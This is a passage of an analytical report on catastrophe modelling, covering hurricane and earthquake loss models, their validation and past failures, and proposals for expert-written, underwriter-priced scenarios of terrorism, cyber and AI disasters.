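Even a long record can leave the rates of rare events uncertain. The reference record in the Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology's *Hurricane Standards Report of Activities* (2025) covers 125 years, in which three Category 5 hurricanes struck Florida. This gives an estimated rate of 0.024 a year, with a 95% interval from 0.005 to 0.07. None of the three struck southwest Florida, so the upper bound there is 3/125, which is also 0.024. The record is therefore consistent with a Category 5 rate in southwest Florida alone as high as the best estimate for the entire state.

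Fitting a smooth curve to the largest values in a short record can overstate rare extremes. Bloemendaal, de Moel and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Estimation of global tropical cyclone wind speed probabilities using the STORM dataset* by treating the dataset's 10,000 simulated years as the truth. They drew 1,000 samples of 38 years each, fitted five standard extreme-value distributions to them, and compared the results with the full simulation. Four of the five distributions gave winds that were substantially too high, especially for return periods above 100 years. The largest error was 117 meters per second, for the 1,000-year wind in the North Atlantic. The main reason is that storms in STORM have a physical limit on their strength, which these distributions don't capture. A modeler who didn't know about that limit could be badly wrong when extrapolating from 38 years, even with perfect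 data.

### Replaying past disasters

A replay calculates losses from the recorded track of a real storm. *Intercomparison of regional loss estimates from global synthetic tropical cyclone models* (Meiler, Vogt and colleagues, 2022) replays Hurricane Maria, which struck Puerto Rico and other Caribbean islands in 2017. The modeled loss was $77 billion, compared with a reported loss of $90 billion (90% confidence range $65 billion to $115 billion).

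This result supports the steps from wind to damage, but it isn't fully independent evidence because researchers had calibrated the damage functions to reported damage from past storms. It also doesn't show how often such storms occur. Meiler and colleagues also used four event sets to estimate how often a loss like Maria's happens somewhere in the North Atlantic. Two gave a return period of about 6 years, another gave 12, and STORM gave 24. The replay result would be the same with any of the four, because a replay takes its storm from the historical record and doesn't use the event set.

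### Comparing models that different groups built

The four estimates for Maria come from a larger comparison. Meiler and colleagues ran each event set through the same wind model, property values and damage functions, so that any difference in losses would come from the simulated storms. The event sets included STORM, CHAZ and one from an MIT model that simulates changes in a storm's strength with physical equations. The simplest, IBTrACS_p, consists of the recorded storms plus 99 randomly shifted copies of each track. The team included people who had built STORM, CHAZ and the MIT model.

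The study estimated losses in four regions: the North Atlantic combined with the Eastern Pacific, the North Indian Ocean, the Western Pacific, and the Southern Hemisphere. For return periods of up to 39 years, the length of the observed record, the losses calculated from real storms were well within the range of the simulated losses.

The models disagreed more about rarer losses. In the North Atlantic and Eastern Pacific, the 100-year loss ranged from $169 billion to $359 billion. In the North Indian Ocean, where only about five storms form each year by their count, it ranged from $40 billion with IBTrACS_p to $246 billion with STORM. It was $109 billion with CHAZ and $106 billion with the MIT model.

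Sampling error also grew with the return period. The modelers drew repeated samples of 1,000 years from each event set to see how much the losses varied. For the 100-year loss, the width of the 90% interval was typically 30% to 60% of the median estimate. This percentage was usually higher for the 1,000-year loss, and it reached 231% for the MIT model in the Southern Hemisphere.

STORM, CHAZ and the MIT model gave fairly similar distributions of losses above $100 billion, except in the North Indian Ocean. About 3% of STORM's storms there caused losses that large, compared with 0.3% to 0.4% in the other two models. Meiler and colleagues advise against using STORM for that ocean. They suspect its statistical equations fail to capture local conditions and produce too many intense storms that reach land.

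A sign of this had already appeared in STORM's original validation. Storms reaching land in the North Indian Ocean had an average central pressure of 968 hPa in STORM and 980 hPa in the record, so the simulated storms were too strong. But the observed standard deviation was 18 hPa, so the difference met the modelers' criterion. The error became obvious only in a comparison of losses.

Losses from IBTrACS_p often failed to match those from the recorded storms, even though every simulated track was a copy of a real one. The event set was too mild because it moved storms without also varying their strength. Making a hundred versions of each known AI incident could introduce a similar bias if the process changes the setting and leaves out what made the incident severe.

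#### A Category 3 storm near Mumbai

Mumbai has few storms on record, and estimates of how often strong ones pass near it vary widely. In STORM, a storm of Category 3 or stronger passes within 150 km of the city about once in 138 years. Bloemendaal and colleagues compare this with a study by Sobel and colleagues, which put the return period at around 500 years. The estimates are much closer for storms of Category 1 or stronger at the same distance, with 66 years in STORM and 49 to 97 years in the other study.

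A 38-year record can barely distinguish the two rates. The chance of no Category 3 storm in that time is 76% under STORM's rate and 93% under the other, lower rate, so a record without one would be only slight evidence for the lower rate. Rejecting STORM's rate at the usual 95% level would take more than 400 years without such a storm.

Sobel and colleagues suspected that they had underestimated the hazard, while a later comparison by Meiler and colleagues suggests that STORM overestimates it in this ocean. The true value could well lie between the two estimates, but a planner in Mumbai should probably consider both.

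#### What agreement between models is worth

Comparisons are a good way to find specific mistakes. Bloemendaal and colleagues checked STORM against other models in 18 cases, and in 13 the wind speeds for a given return period were within 5 meters per second. The largest gap was 18 meters per second in Darwin, Australia, which is near the border between two of STORM's ocean basins. The program cuts off storms from the South Pacific when they reach that border. STORM's winds were also too low in Palau and Micronesia, apparently because the program doesn't simulate storms south of 5°N in the Western Pacific.

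Agreement among the models is weaker evidence because they share inputs. Storm frequency in the MIT model, STORM and CHAZ depends on the observed record, so an error in that record would affect all three. The comparison also uses the same damage functions for every model, so an error in them would affect every loss without making the models disagree.

### Comparing modeled with paid losses after a new disaster

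A new hurricane tests the model against data that nobody could have used to build it. The test counts only if the modeling firm freezes the model before the storm arrives. If the firm revises the damage functions after seeing the claims, a good match with those claims is no longer a prediction.

Insurers also have to wait for reliable loss figures. *Catastrophe Models*, a presentation for actuaries (Lynch, 2019), gives an early estimate of $7.3 billion for Hurricane Andrew's insured losses, less than half the final total. A model that matched the early estimate would have seemed accurate until that estimate was revised.

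Total losses alone can hide errors that cancel out, such as overestimating damage to brick houses and underestimating damage to wooden ones. Comparing losses by county, construction type and coverage type is more informative, and one storm can then provide thousands of observations of damage.

But as with AIR's estimate for Andrew, one storm can't test the yearly rates. Several severe hurricanes within a few decades would be evidence against a very low rate, though that test again relies on counting rare events.

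### Outside review in Florida

Florida's legislature created the Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology in 1995 to decide which models insurers may use to justify their home insurance rates. Insurers may not adjust the results of an accepted model. The law provides for twelve members, including actuaries, a meteorologist, a statistician and the state's insurance consumer advocate. As of November 1, 2025, five seats were vacant, including those for meteorology and statistics, but a team of outside specialists also examines the models for the Commission.

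The current standards, adopted on October 28, 2025, cover the whole chain from storms to insurance payments. Their main statistical requirements include the following:

- The simulated landfall rates have to be consistent with the record for each category of hurricane and each part of the coast, and modelers must justify any differences.
- The sampling error from running a limited number of simulated years has to be below 2.5% of the estimated average loss in each county.
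- Modelers have to vary all the important inputs together and work out which ones contribute most to the uncertainty.
- Modeled losses have to match insurers' claims without systematic bias. The comparison must include Hurricanes Irma, Michael and Ian, as well as Helene and Milton where data are available.

The Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology also requires tests of how well probability distributions fit the data. Its own record can serve as an example. Florida had 75 hurricane landfalls in 125 years, or 0.6 a year, counting each hurricane once. The table compares the record with a Poisson distribution that has this average:

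| Hurricanes in a year | Years observed | Years expected |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 74 | 69 |
| 1 | 31 | 41 |
| 2 | 16 | 12 |
| 3 or more | 4 | 3 |

A chi-square test, which adds up the squared differences between observed and expected counts, each divided by the expected count, gives a p-value of about 0.11. Differences at least this large would arise by chance about one time in nine, so the test does not reject the Poisson distribution. However, there were 20 years with two or more hurricanes, compared with the 15 expected under the Poisson distribution. If hurricanes do cluster, a model using this distribution will underestimate losses in the worst years. The Commission warns that a chi-square test may not be rigorous enough.

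The standards are less demanding about held-out data. Modelers must list the years they used for fitting and for validation, but the main historical record serves both purposes. A match with that record is therefore often the weakest kind of check. Comparisons with claims are stronger when the hurricane came after the model was fixed.

Much of the evidence is confidential because modeling firms don't want competitors to see how their models work, so the specialists inspect the models at the firms' offices. They reviewed Verisk's hurricane model on March 24–27, 2025, according to the Commission's *Professional Team Report* (2025). Commission members can discuss trade secrets in closed meetings but have to vote in public.

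Six organizations had models accepted under the 2023 standards. Each acceptance is for a particular use and a limited time. For example, in a June 2025 letter, the Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology (2025) found Moody's model acceptable until November 1, 2027, for estimating hurricane losses in Florida residential rate filings.

The law asks the Commission to judge whether models are "accurate or reliable", and its definitions of these words are modest. An accurate model meets the standards, which the Commission says can't necessarily mean conforming exactly to known facts. A reliable model gives statistically similar results when run repeatedly, without known bias. Modelers have to report losses for return periods of up to 10,000 years, but a 125-year record can't confirm those figures. Two models could both pass with very different estimates of the 1,000-year loss.

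Even so, the review is very useful because it requires firms to document their assumptions, explain differences from the record and show their work to experts they didn't choose. A user who sees only the final loss curve can't make firms do any of this.

### Can anyone test a 200-year estimate?

An estimate of a city's 200-year loss can be tested, even though nobody will watch the city for thousands of years to see whether a loss that large happens once in 200 years.

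The rate of a rare event can be partly checked by testing the components used to calculate it. Florida had 16 landfalls of Category 4 or 5 hurricanes in 125 years, or about one every 8 years. If one in 25 of them hits a particular city, the city will be hit about once in 200 years. The statewide rate is much easier to check than the city's, though even with 16 events, its 95% interval runs from one landfall every 5 years to one every 14.

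The share that hits the city is harder to estimate. Estimating it from all hurricanes assumes that strong ones come ashore in the same places as weak ones, which Florida's record gives reason to doubt. Counting a hurricane once in each region it struck, northwest Florida had 30 of the state's 84 landfalls but only 2 of the 16 at Category 4 or 5. We would expect about 6 if the assumption were right. So testing the components of an estimate can expose a bad assumption, even when the final estimate is far beyond the record.

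Pooling many regions also helps. Suppose a model gives a 200-year wind speed for each of 50 regions, and each region has 38 years of observations. Over those 1,900 region-years, winds should exceed the 200-year level about 9.5 times. If the regions are independent and the model is right, the count will be between 4 and 16 about 97% of the time. If such winds are twice as common as the model implies, the count has about a 70% chance of exceeding 16.

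Regions aren't fully independent. A single storm can hit several of them, and a warm ocean can make a whole season worse, so the count will vary more than calculated here. The test also applies only to the average across regions, so a model that underestimates the risk in Florida and overestimates it in Texas could pass.

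## What catastrophe models have missed

Statistical tests can detect a wrong rate, but they rarely reveal a cause of loss that the modelers left out. Insurers call losses from such causes non-modeled losses, and often learn of them only when claims arrive. Such omissions, along with bad property data and careless use of the models' results, contributed to unexpected losses in five disasters between 2005 and 2024.

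### Hurricane Katrina (2005)

Hurricane Katrina reached Louisiana and Mississippi on August 29, 2005. Its storm surge, the seawater that the wind pushed ashore, rose above 25 feet in parts of Mississippi and overwhelmed the levees of New Orleans. About 80% of the city was under water at the peak, according to Verisk's *Through the Eye of the Storm*.

The modeling firms' surge models made no allowance for levee breaches, as Clark wrote in Carrier Management, and they predicted too little surge for a Category 3 hurricane, Katrina's strength at landfall. Robert Muir-Wood of RMS, a rival of AIR that later became part of Moody's, wrote in *The lessons from “last year’s” catastrophes* that Katrina had been a Category 5 storm the day before and still brought a Category 5 surge. The height of a surge depends on the storm's size, the inertia of the water and the wind at landfall, as RMS (2007) pointed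 out. On the Mississippi coast, people regarded Hurricane Camille as the worst possible storm and stayed in houses outside the official flood zones. Katrina's surge was higher than Camille's, and 235 people died in the state.

Estimates of the insured loss changed a lot over the following months:

| Estimate | Insured loss ($ billion) |
|---|---|
| EQECAT, September 2, wind only | 9–17 |
| AIR, September 2, wind only | 12–26 |
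| RMS, September 2, wind only | 20–35 |
| RMS, September 10 | up to 60 |
| AIR, later estimate with some flood damage | 34.0 |
| Property Claim Services, industry tally by May 2006 | 38.1 |

The reinsurance broker Holborn (2005) collected the wind-only estimates and warned within weeks that they were all too low because of non-modeled exposures. Insurance Journal (2005) reported the $60 billion figure. The last two come from *Why Don’t Catastrophe Models Work?* (Lalonde, 2006), a presentation by an AIR executive. PropertyCasualty360's *5 major changes in PC insurance since Hurricane Katrina* (2015) later put the insured loss above $41 billion.

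AIR's later estimate was only 11% below the industry tally, but AIR made it with hindsight. AIR added 30% for demand surge, the rise in repair costs after a large disaster, and assumed that private insurers would pay for 10% of the $43.9 billion it estimated in damage from flooding and storm surge. About half of that damage came from the flooding of New Orleans. On these figures, the levee failures did more than $22 billion of damage but directly cost private insurers only about $2 billion. A model could therefore have missed the levee failures, the worst part of the disaster, and still come fairly close to the total insured loss.

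Bad exposure data probably mattered more to many insurers. When AIR examined its clients' records, nine out of ten commercial properties had replacement values below a standard engineering estimate. Some databases listed buildings at $25 per square foot, as Lalonde recalled in Insurance Journal's *Lessons learned from 2005's Katrina and 2006's calm hurricane season* (2007). More than half of the companies lacked information on construction or use for over a third of their policies. AIR's program fills such gaps with an average for the area, and entering the correct building type could raise the loss estimate by 50% to 80%.

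Many insurers also relied on one headline number, such as the 250-year loss, which the industry calls a probable maximum loss. Suppose an insurer's 250-year loss is $500 million, and only storms in Florida could cost it that much. The insurer then sells so many policies in Mississippi that the worst storm there would cost it $400 million instead of $100 million. The yearly rate of losses of $500 million or more stays the same, so the 250-year loss doesn't change. Clark reports that insurers did overlook concentrations of property in areas that didn't determine their headline number.

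After Katrina, the modeling firms improved their surge models and became more pessimistic about flood defenses. They also recalibrated their damage functions, in one case with $25 billion of Katrina claims, according to Insurance Post's *The final blow*. Cleary (2006), a Guy Carpenter executive, reports in the presentation *Catastrophe Modeling* that the new version of RMS's model raised its estimate of the average annual loss for commercial property by 120% and of the 100-year loss by 85%. Part of the increase came from a forecast of more frequent hurricanes over the next few years. AIR made a similar forecast but advised its clients to keep using long-term rates. Cleary asked whether insurers should set prices with tools whose results can double from one version to the next.

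### The Tohoku earthquake (2011)

Before March 2011, the Japanese government's earthquake maps showed a lower hazard on the Tohoku coast, in the northeast, than on the coast farther south. The mapmakers gave a 99% chance of a magnitude 7.5 earthquake off Miyagi, in Tohoku, within 30 years. They expected the largest earthquakes along that part of the Japan Trench, where one tectonic plate slides under another, to be between magnitude 7 and 8.

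The earthquake that struck Japan on March 11, 2011 had a magnitude of 9 and released about 150 times the energy of the one forecasters had expected. Its tsunami went over seawalls 10 meters high. More than 19,000 people died or went missing, and the damage was at least $200 billion.

*Why earthquake hazard maps often fail and what to do about it* (Stein, Geller and Liu, 2012) traces the low maximum magnitude assumed off Tohoku to a theory from 1980. Seismologists had compared the largest known earthquake at each trench and found magnitude 9 only where young ocean floor was sinking quickly. The floor off Tohoku didn't fit that description. But earthquakes of magnitude 9 happen less than once a decade worldwide, and reliable measurements go back only to about 1950, so the record was too short to show the largest earthquake that many trenches could produce. The Sumatra earthquake of 2004 had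 already contradicted the theory, with a magnitude of 9.3 where the theory's maximum was about 8.

The mapmakers also assumed that different segments of the trench would not break together. In 2011, five of them did. An earthquake's magnitude depends on its seismic moment,

$$M_0 = \mu D A$$

where $\mu$ is the stiffness of the rock, $D$ is the average distance that the fault slips, and $A$ is the area that breaks. Each whole step in magnitude multiplies the moment by about 32. If five segments could each produce a magnitude 8 earthquake, their combined moment would give a magnitude of only about 8.5. To reach 9, the fault also had to slip about six times as far as in a magnitude 8 earthquake. This matters for the tsunami, which typically runs up to a height of about twice the slip. Adding up the separate earthquakes would therefore still have understated the danger.

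Evidence for a larger earthquake was available, but the mapmakers hadn't yet incorporated it. Geologists had described deposits from a huge tsunami in 869 in a study published in 2001, and satellite measurements showed strain building up faster than the theory implied. Some villages had stone tablets warning people not to build below a certain height.

These maps give probabilities of shaking, so there is no modeled loss to compare with the $200 billion. Much of the affected area had strong shaking (6-lower on the Japanese intensity scale) within two years of the 2010 map, which had put the chance of it there at less than 0.1% in 30 years, or about once in 30,000 years.

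The government's mapmakers later raised their hazard estimates for both the east and west coasts. Planners chose new seawalls about 12 meters high, which would not stop a repeat of the 2011 tsunami, and intended to rely on warnings, evacuation and land-use rules for anything that large. Winspear (2016), in *Lessons and Challenges in Catastrophe Management in APAC*, a presentation from the reinsurer SCOR, reports that a December 2011 policy change required designers of tsunami defenses for nuclear plants to consider the largest possible earthquake and tsunami.

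### The Christchurch earthquakes (2010–2011)

New Zealand's insurers were mostly worried about an earthquake in Wellington. On September 4, 2010, a magnitude 7.1 earthquake struck about 40 km west of Christchurch, on a fault that nobody had identified. On February 22, 2011, a smaller earthquake on another unknown fault struck beneath the city and killed 185 people.

Stein and colleagues report that the shaking in February was much stronger than the hazard map had predicted for the next 10,000 years. But in a chapter of *Extreme events and insurance* (2012), edited by Courbage and Stahel, Muir-Wood notes that a 1991 study for the country's Earthquake Commission (EQC) had expected shaking of intensity VIII in Christchurch about every 55 years. The February earthquake reached at least that intensity. The two figures don't measure exactly the same thing, but an insurer could have used them to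 justify very different prices.

Much of the damage in Christchurch came from liquefaction. When an earthquake shakes loose, wet sand, the grains pack together and the water pressure rises until the ground behaves like a liquid. Buildings sink or tilt, and pipes break. About a quarter of the buildings in the city center were no longer vertical. The city council had published a detailed map of the liquefaction risk in 2004, so local engineers knew of the danger. In *The lessons from “last year’s” catastrophes*, Muir-Wood writes that the severe liquefaction could end up costing more than the shaking, and that modelers would have to model it separately from then on.

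EQC, which insures most of the country's homes, had also planned for only one disaster at a time and for up to 150,000 claims. *Planning for Loss or Complexity?* (Cowan, Dunne and Griffiths, 2016) reports that claims from 14 separate earthquakes and aftershocks totaled about three times that maximum. A court then ruled that EQC's cover renewed after each earthquake, so EQC had to work out which one had caused which damage. Its loss models were not calibrated for this. EQC (2019) acknowledged that it had not prepared adequately, but warned against judging its plans with hindsight.

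According to Insurance Times' *The damage survey of New Zealand's second-biggest earthquake*, AIR estimated insured losses of NZ$2.7 billion to NZ$6 billion for the September earthquake alone, which agreed well with early figures from insurers. Claims from the whole sequence came to about NZ$38 billion. That total includes other earthquakes, so the difference does not measure the error in AIR's estimate.

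The insurers' own estimates better show how uncertain the damage was. *Funding and reserving Canterbury earthquake insurance claims* (Cole, 2021) found that their best estimates roughly doubled between June 2011 and December 2016, although the worst earthquakes were over by then. Costs from the February earthquake exceeded eight insurers' reinsurance. One insurer went into liquidation, and the government had to rescue another.

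RMS later rebuilt every part of its New Zealand earthquake model, according to Moody's *New Zealand Earthquake*. The country's central bank now requires insurers to hold enough reinsurance and capital to cover a 1,000-year earthquake.

### The Thai floods (2011)

Few insurers had modeled floods in Thailand. Winspear says that in 2010 the industry did not formally recognize flood as a source of its largest losses there. Some reinsurance contracts did not limit the reinsurer's losses from a single flood.

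In late 2011, floods that lasted for weeks covered industrial parks on the plain around Bangkok. Developers had chosen the sites in the 1990s because the land was cheap. Insured losses came to $15 billion to $18 billion, more than four times what all Thai non-life insurers had collected in premiums the year before. Most of the losses came from about 1,000 industrial policies. The floods weren't very unusual. Bangkok had 13 major floods between 1785 and 2011, and the Thai authority in charge of industrial estates put the return period of the 2011 flood at about 70 years.

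Factories far from the water also had to stop production because they couldn't get parts. Some manufacturers had already suffered shortages after the Tohoku earthquake in March. A company can insure against a supplier's closure, but as late as 2006 AIR's models did not include such indirect business interruption. To model it, the modeler has to know who supplies whom, and a list of insured buildings doesn't include that information.

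Winspear gives an example of how linked losses can exceed an insurer's reinsurance, even when the insurer has a model. An insurer covers three large industrial sites and keeps 20 million of the risk on each. It buys reinsurance for up to 48 million per disaster, which matches its modeled 500-year loss. If one disaster destroys all three sites, the insurer's share is 60 million, which is 12 million more than the reinsurance covers.

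Whether this is a 500-year event depends on how the modelers link the damage at the three sites. Suppose a flood reaches all of them and each has a 20% chance of being a total loss. If the outcomes are independent, the chance of losing all three is $0.2^3$, or 0.8%. If the sites have the same design and stand in the same depth of water, it could be close to 20%. Winspear suspects that models treat such losses as more independent than they are, and notes that a 1999 earthquake in Turkey heavily damaged modern industrial plants within 20 km of the fault.

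After the floods, insurers in Thailand raised prices and limited flood cover, in some cases to 20% of the insured amount. RMS began to look for similar concentrations of factories in other countries.

### Hurricane Helene (2024)

Helene caused severe floods and landslides far from the coast, including around Asheville, in the mountains of North Carolina. *The Ghost of Hurricane Katrina Haunts Catastrophe Modelers* (Naik, 2025) quotes a report by the insurance broker Jencap that says traditional models had focused on the coast and underestimated inland flooding. The evidence for this case is the weakest of the five, because Naik gives no modeled loss to compare with the actual one.

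Eighteen years before Helene, Lalonde and Cleary had each listed inland flooding among the losses that hurricane models left out. Muir-Wood writes that Hurricanes Harvey in 2017 and Florence in 2018 showed again how much rain a stalled hurricane can produce. By then RMS had separate flood models.

Clark told Naik that insurers won't sell flood insurance if they lack good models to price it, while people in vulnerable places find it too expensive. Many homeowners in Helene's path had no flood insurance because they lived outside the official flood zones. Much of the loss therefore fell on them and never appeared in insurers' claims. Because there are few policies, modelers also have few claims they can use to improve the damage functions. In August 2025, almost a year after Helene, Naik still counted floods among the models' significant blind spots.

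### Types of failure

The five cases contain at least six different kinds of mistake:

| Failure | Examples | Evidence available beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Event missing from the set | Floods near Bangkok | 13 major floods since 1785 |
| Ceiling set too low | Magnitudes off Tohoku | Tsunami deposits from 869; Sumatra in 2004 |
| Damage mechanism missing | Levee breaches, liquefaction, inland flooding | Christchurch's 2004 soil map; modelers' own lists of omissions |
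| Exposure data wrong | Commercial buildings hit by Katrina | Values of $25 per square foot |
| Linked losses treated as separate | Trench segments, neighboring factories, repeated earthquakes | Earlier earthquakes elsewhere that broke several segments |
| Output misused | Reliance on the 250-year loss | The insurer's own records of where its policies were |

Simulating more years would not have corrected any of these errors. Each type needs its own remedy. Making the simulated storms more realistic doesn't correct a building's recorded value, and adding liquefaction to the damage functions won't reveal an unknown fault. The counterparts of these errors in agent testing also need separate remedies.

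The right-hand column makes the failures look easier to avoid than they were. People can nearly always find a warning after a disaster, but they don't count the warnings that no disaster followed. It would have been unreasonable to expect EQC to plan for 14 damaging earthquakes, since it knew of no such sequence in a modern city. But some of the checks were easy. An insurer didn't need new science to notice that nobody could rebuild an office block for $25 per square foot, or that Bangkok floods about every 18 years.

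### Can one disaster prove a model wrong?

Modelers reply that their models give probabilities, which one event can't refute. After Katrina, Lalonde pointed out that AIR's exceedance probability curve had already included hurricane losses as large as Katrina's and larger. Stein and colleagues likewise accept that unexpected shaking doesn't necessarily prove a hazard map wrong. Shaking with a 0.1% chance will sometimes happen, and the mapmakers may just have had bad luck.

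This defense is sound if the model could have produced the event and the only dispute is how often such events occur. An insurer that covers 100 independent regions should expect a 100-year loss in one of them about once a year.

Even then, the event is evidence. Suppose one model gives a loss a return period of 200 years and a rival gives it 50. The loss is about four times as likely in a given year under the rival. An insurer that had considered the first model four times as credible should, after one such loss, consider the two about equally credible.

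Repeated surprises weaken the defense further. Stein and colleagues cite a study of large earthquakes since a global hazard map was published in 1999, which found that the shaking was often significantly stronger than predicted. They concede that the comparison is biased, because it includes only places that had a large earthquake and ignores places that had none. Their criticism of the maps is also disputed. Mulargia, Stark and Geller (2017) mention a critical comment by the seismologist Arthur Frankel and a published reply.

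The defense fails when the modelers left out the event or the way it does damage. If they rule out magnitude 9 earthquakes on a trench, a single one proves them wrong. Katrina is harder to judge, because the size of the loss was within AIR's range. But a national curve can include losses of that size from storms in Florida and still understate the danger on the Gulf Coast. Even if the curve was right about the country as a whole, it would have been of little use to a company with most of its property in Louisiana. Clark, who founded AIR, called the criticism "partly justified" and said the estimates for the Gulf region had been too low, according to ProgramBusiness' *Katrina drove criticism change and innovation in cat models*.

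Modelers also blamed their clients. Lalonde said that insurers had entered bad data and failed to add anything for non-modeled losses. An RMS executive described insurers' exposure data as "outdated, incomplete, poorly resolved and miscoded" in Canadian Underwriter's *Katrina indicates shortfalls of cat models*. The modelers had a good case on the data, but their complaint about non-modeled losses is less fair. AIR advised clients to estimate these losses from past disasters, but acknowledged that they depended heavily on the unique nature of each event. Insurers also had no better record of levee failures than the modelers did.

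Warnings about omissions can also get lost as results move up through a company. Newton (2014), in *Catastrophe models: Traps and pitfalls*, says the modeler is the most suspicious of a result, managers are less so, and the board may treat the summary as the truth. Newton recommends telling senior managers how large the uncertainty is and adding an explicit margin for it.

Adding a margin or raising a rate can make up for an underestimate, but it doesn't show what a model has left out. The Japanese mapmakers already gave a magnitude 7.5 earthquake off Miyagi a 99% chance. Raising that figure to 100% would not have warned the people behind the seawalls about a larger earthquake.

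## Terrorism, cyber and AI scenarios written and priced by experts

Modelers can calculate how a hurricane weakens over land, but no equation gives the chance that someone will bomb a city or break into a cloud provider next year. For such perils, insurers ask experts to write scenarios. Underwriters, who decide which risks an insurer accepts and at what price, estimate what each event would cost. Sometimes they or other experts also estimate how often it would happen. Several groups have proposed doing the same for AI.

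### Scenarios with losses but no rates

Under the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program, the US government shares insurers' losses from large terrorist attacks. The Treasury regularly collects data from the insurers, and its request includes a hypothetical attack. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) quotes one in which a car bomb spreads radioactive material over part of Atlanta. The scenario specifies the time, place, materials, wind and affected area. Insurers have to estimate their losses in that area from property damage, business interruption and workers' compensation claims.

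An insurer can estimate its loss from a list of its policies in the area and some assumptions about damage, because the Treasury doesn't ask how likely the attack is. All the insurers consider the same attack, so the Treasury can add up their losses. The sum would mean very little if each insurer had chosen its own worst case.

Lloyd's Realistic Disaster Scenarios, which cover terrorism and cyber attacks as well as natural disasters, also let Lloyd's see whether many of its syndicates would suffer large losses from the same event. But a syndicate can look safe by selling fewer policies where the listed disasters strike and more elsewhere. Before Hurricane Katrina, insurers that watched only their 250-year loss could also miss risks that their chosen measure didn't capture.

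Neither exercise gives an insurer the rate it needs to set a premium.

### Setting rates for people who adapt

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, modeling firms added terrorism to the perils they covered. A terrorism model combines possible targets with possible weapons and calculates the damage from each combination. Modelers can calculate the damage from an explosion largely from physics, but they rely largely on opinion for the rate of attacks. They typically ask people with intelligence or counterterrorism experience how many attacks to expect and which targets and weapons attackers would prefer. They then divide the total rate among the simulated attacks.

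Attackers also respond to defenses, whereas a hurricane doesn't avoid a town because its residents have put up shutters. Suppose experts expect 0.1 attacks a year on three targets, and think the attackers' preferences are in the ratio 5:3:2. Guards then make target A much less attractive, so that the ratio becomes 1:3:2. The table shows the yearly rates if the deterred attackers give up, and if they switch to another target:

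| Target | Loss ($ million) | Rate before | Rate if they give up | Rate if they switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 0.050 | 0.010 | 0.017 |
| B | 400 | 0.030 | 0.030 | 0.050 |
| C | 200 | 0.020 | 0.020 | 0.033 |
| Average annual loss ($ million) | | 66 | 26 | 43 |

If the attackers switch, the guards still reduce the average annual loss, but by $23 million instead of $40 million, and target B becomes more dangerous than before. A modeler who lowers the attack rate at A and leaves the other rates unchanged will therefore overestimate the guards' benefit. Real attackers probably switch in some cases and not in others, and there are too few attacks to measure the proportions.

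Cyber models also have to deal with adaptive attackers, and geography is little help. In *AI Catastrophe Risk*, Laux, Anderson and Tenenbaum describe the event catalog at their firm, CyberCube, which sells cyber risk models. Each event has an attacker, a set of techniques, a technology that many companies depend on, and the resulting harm. The modeler needs to know which companies share a supplier, as a modeler of the Thai floods needed to know which factories did. The record of past attacks also goes out of date quickly. Laux and colleagues write that the time between the discovery of a software flaw and its use in attacks is shrinking from months to hours.

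Carpenter and colleagues cite a 2023 review of cyber insurance research by Awiszus and colleagues, which found that few papers had analyzed loss sizes empirically. Insurers rely on expert opinion and on correcting their models as claims come in. Those corrections work for frequent losses, but claims from a very large cyber attack would arrive too late to help.

Liability models estimate what companies might have to pay after lawsuits. Asbestos is the classic example, with claims against many companies over several decades. The event in such a model is a product or practice that turns out to be harmful. Modelers have to judge who sold or used it, how many people it hurt, and what courts would award. To estimate how often such events happen, they have little more than scientific research on possible harms, past mass lawsuits and expert judgment.

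Courts and lawyers adapt as well. Lawyers choose whom to sue, and one ruling can change the cost of thousands of claims, as happened after the Christchurch earthquakes. Laux and colleagues list, among other cases, a lawsuit by authors against Anthropic over its use of pirated books to train Claude, which Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion. A modeler could not have estimated that cost just by counting the books.

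### Dark Speculation

Carpenter and colleagues want to run exercises like the Treasury's routinely for AI. They divide disasters into those people have observed, those people have only imagined, and those nobody has yet imagined. Writing scenarios moves disasters from the third group to the second, so analysts don't have to wait for them to happen. Carpenter and colleagues want to avoid treating the worst event on record as the worst possible, which is roughly the mistake Japan's earthquake mapmakers made about the Tohoku coast.

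In each round, an agency, which could be a public body, a nonprofit or an insurer, writes a detailed story of an AI disaster. A separate group of underwriters estimates its probability and the loss it would cause. The agency then combines these estimates with those for past disasters and publishes the result. It should stop when another round would cost more than it is worth.

The writers and the underwriters are separate because Carpenter and colleagues worry that a frightening story could inflate the estimate, which might in turn lead a regulator to delay or ban a useful technology. Underwriters who didn't write the story are freer to give it a very low rate. This is plausible, but the Treasury's data call is only partial evidence for it, because insurers there estimate losses from a story somebody else wrote but aren't asked how probable it is.

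#### What an analyst misses by not speculating

The proposal describes losses with a compound Poisson process, which is standard in insurance:

$$X(t)=\sum_{i=1}^{N(t)} Z_i$$

Here $N(t)$, the number of disasters up to time $t$, follows a Poisson distribution, and $Z_i$, the loss from the $i$-th disaster, is drawn at random from a distribution of sizes. If disasters occur at a rate of $\lambda$ per year and cost $\xi$ on average, the expected loss is $\lambda\xi$ per year.

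Carpenter and colleagues compare the experts with an analyst who doesn't speculate systematically and notices each imagined risk only with probability $\pi$. On average, the analyst's estimate differs from the experts' by

$$\text{bias}=\sum_k(\pi_k-1)\,\hat\lambda_k\,\hat\xi_k$$

where the sum runs over the kinds of risk and the hats mark the experts' estimates. Suppose there is one kind of risk, with an estimated rate of 0.05 a year and an average loss of $2 billion. The experts expect to lose $100 million a year. An analyst who notices 30% of such risks will have an average estimate of $30 million, so the bias is (0.3 − 1) × 0.05 × $2 billion, or −$70 million a year.

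The analyst also underestimates how much yearly losses vary. If every disaster costs $2 billion, the standard deviation of the yearly loss is about $447 million by the experts' figures and $245 million by the analyst's.

But the formula measures the shortfall against the experts' own estimate, not the true expected loss. If the real rate is 0.005, the true expected loss is only $10 million a year, so the analyst's figure is $20 million too high and the experts' is $90 million too high. The formula still gives a shortfall of $70 million. Counting more risks produces a larger total, but whether that total is more accurate depends on how good the experts are.

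Carpenter and colleagues do allow for errors in the experts' loss estimates, but assume that these average out to zero. They also say that even biased speculation is better than none if it generates new scenarios. That seems too strong, because a new scenario with a rate ten times too high can make the total worse, as in this example. The scenario may still be useful for other purposes.

#### How much does one story stand for?

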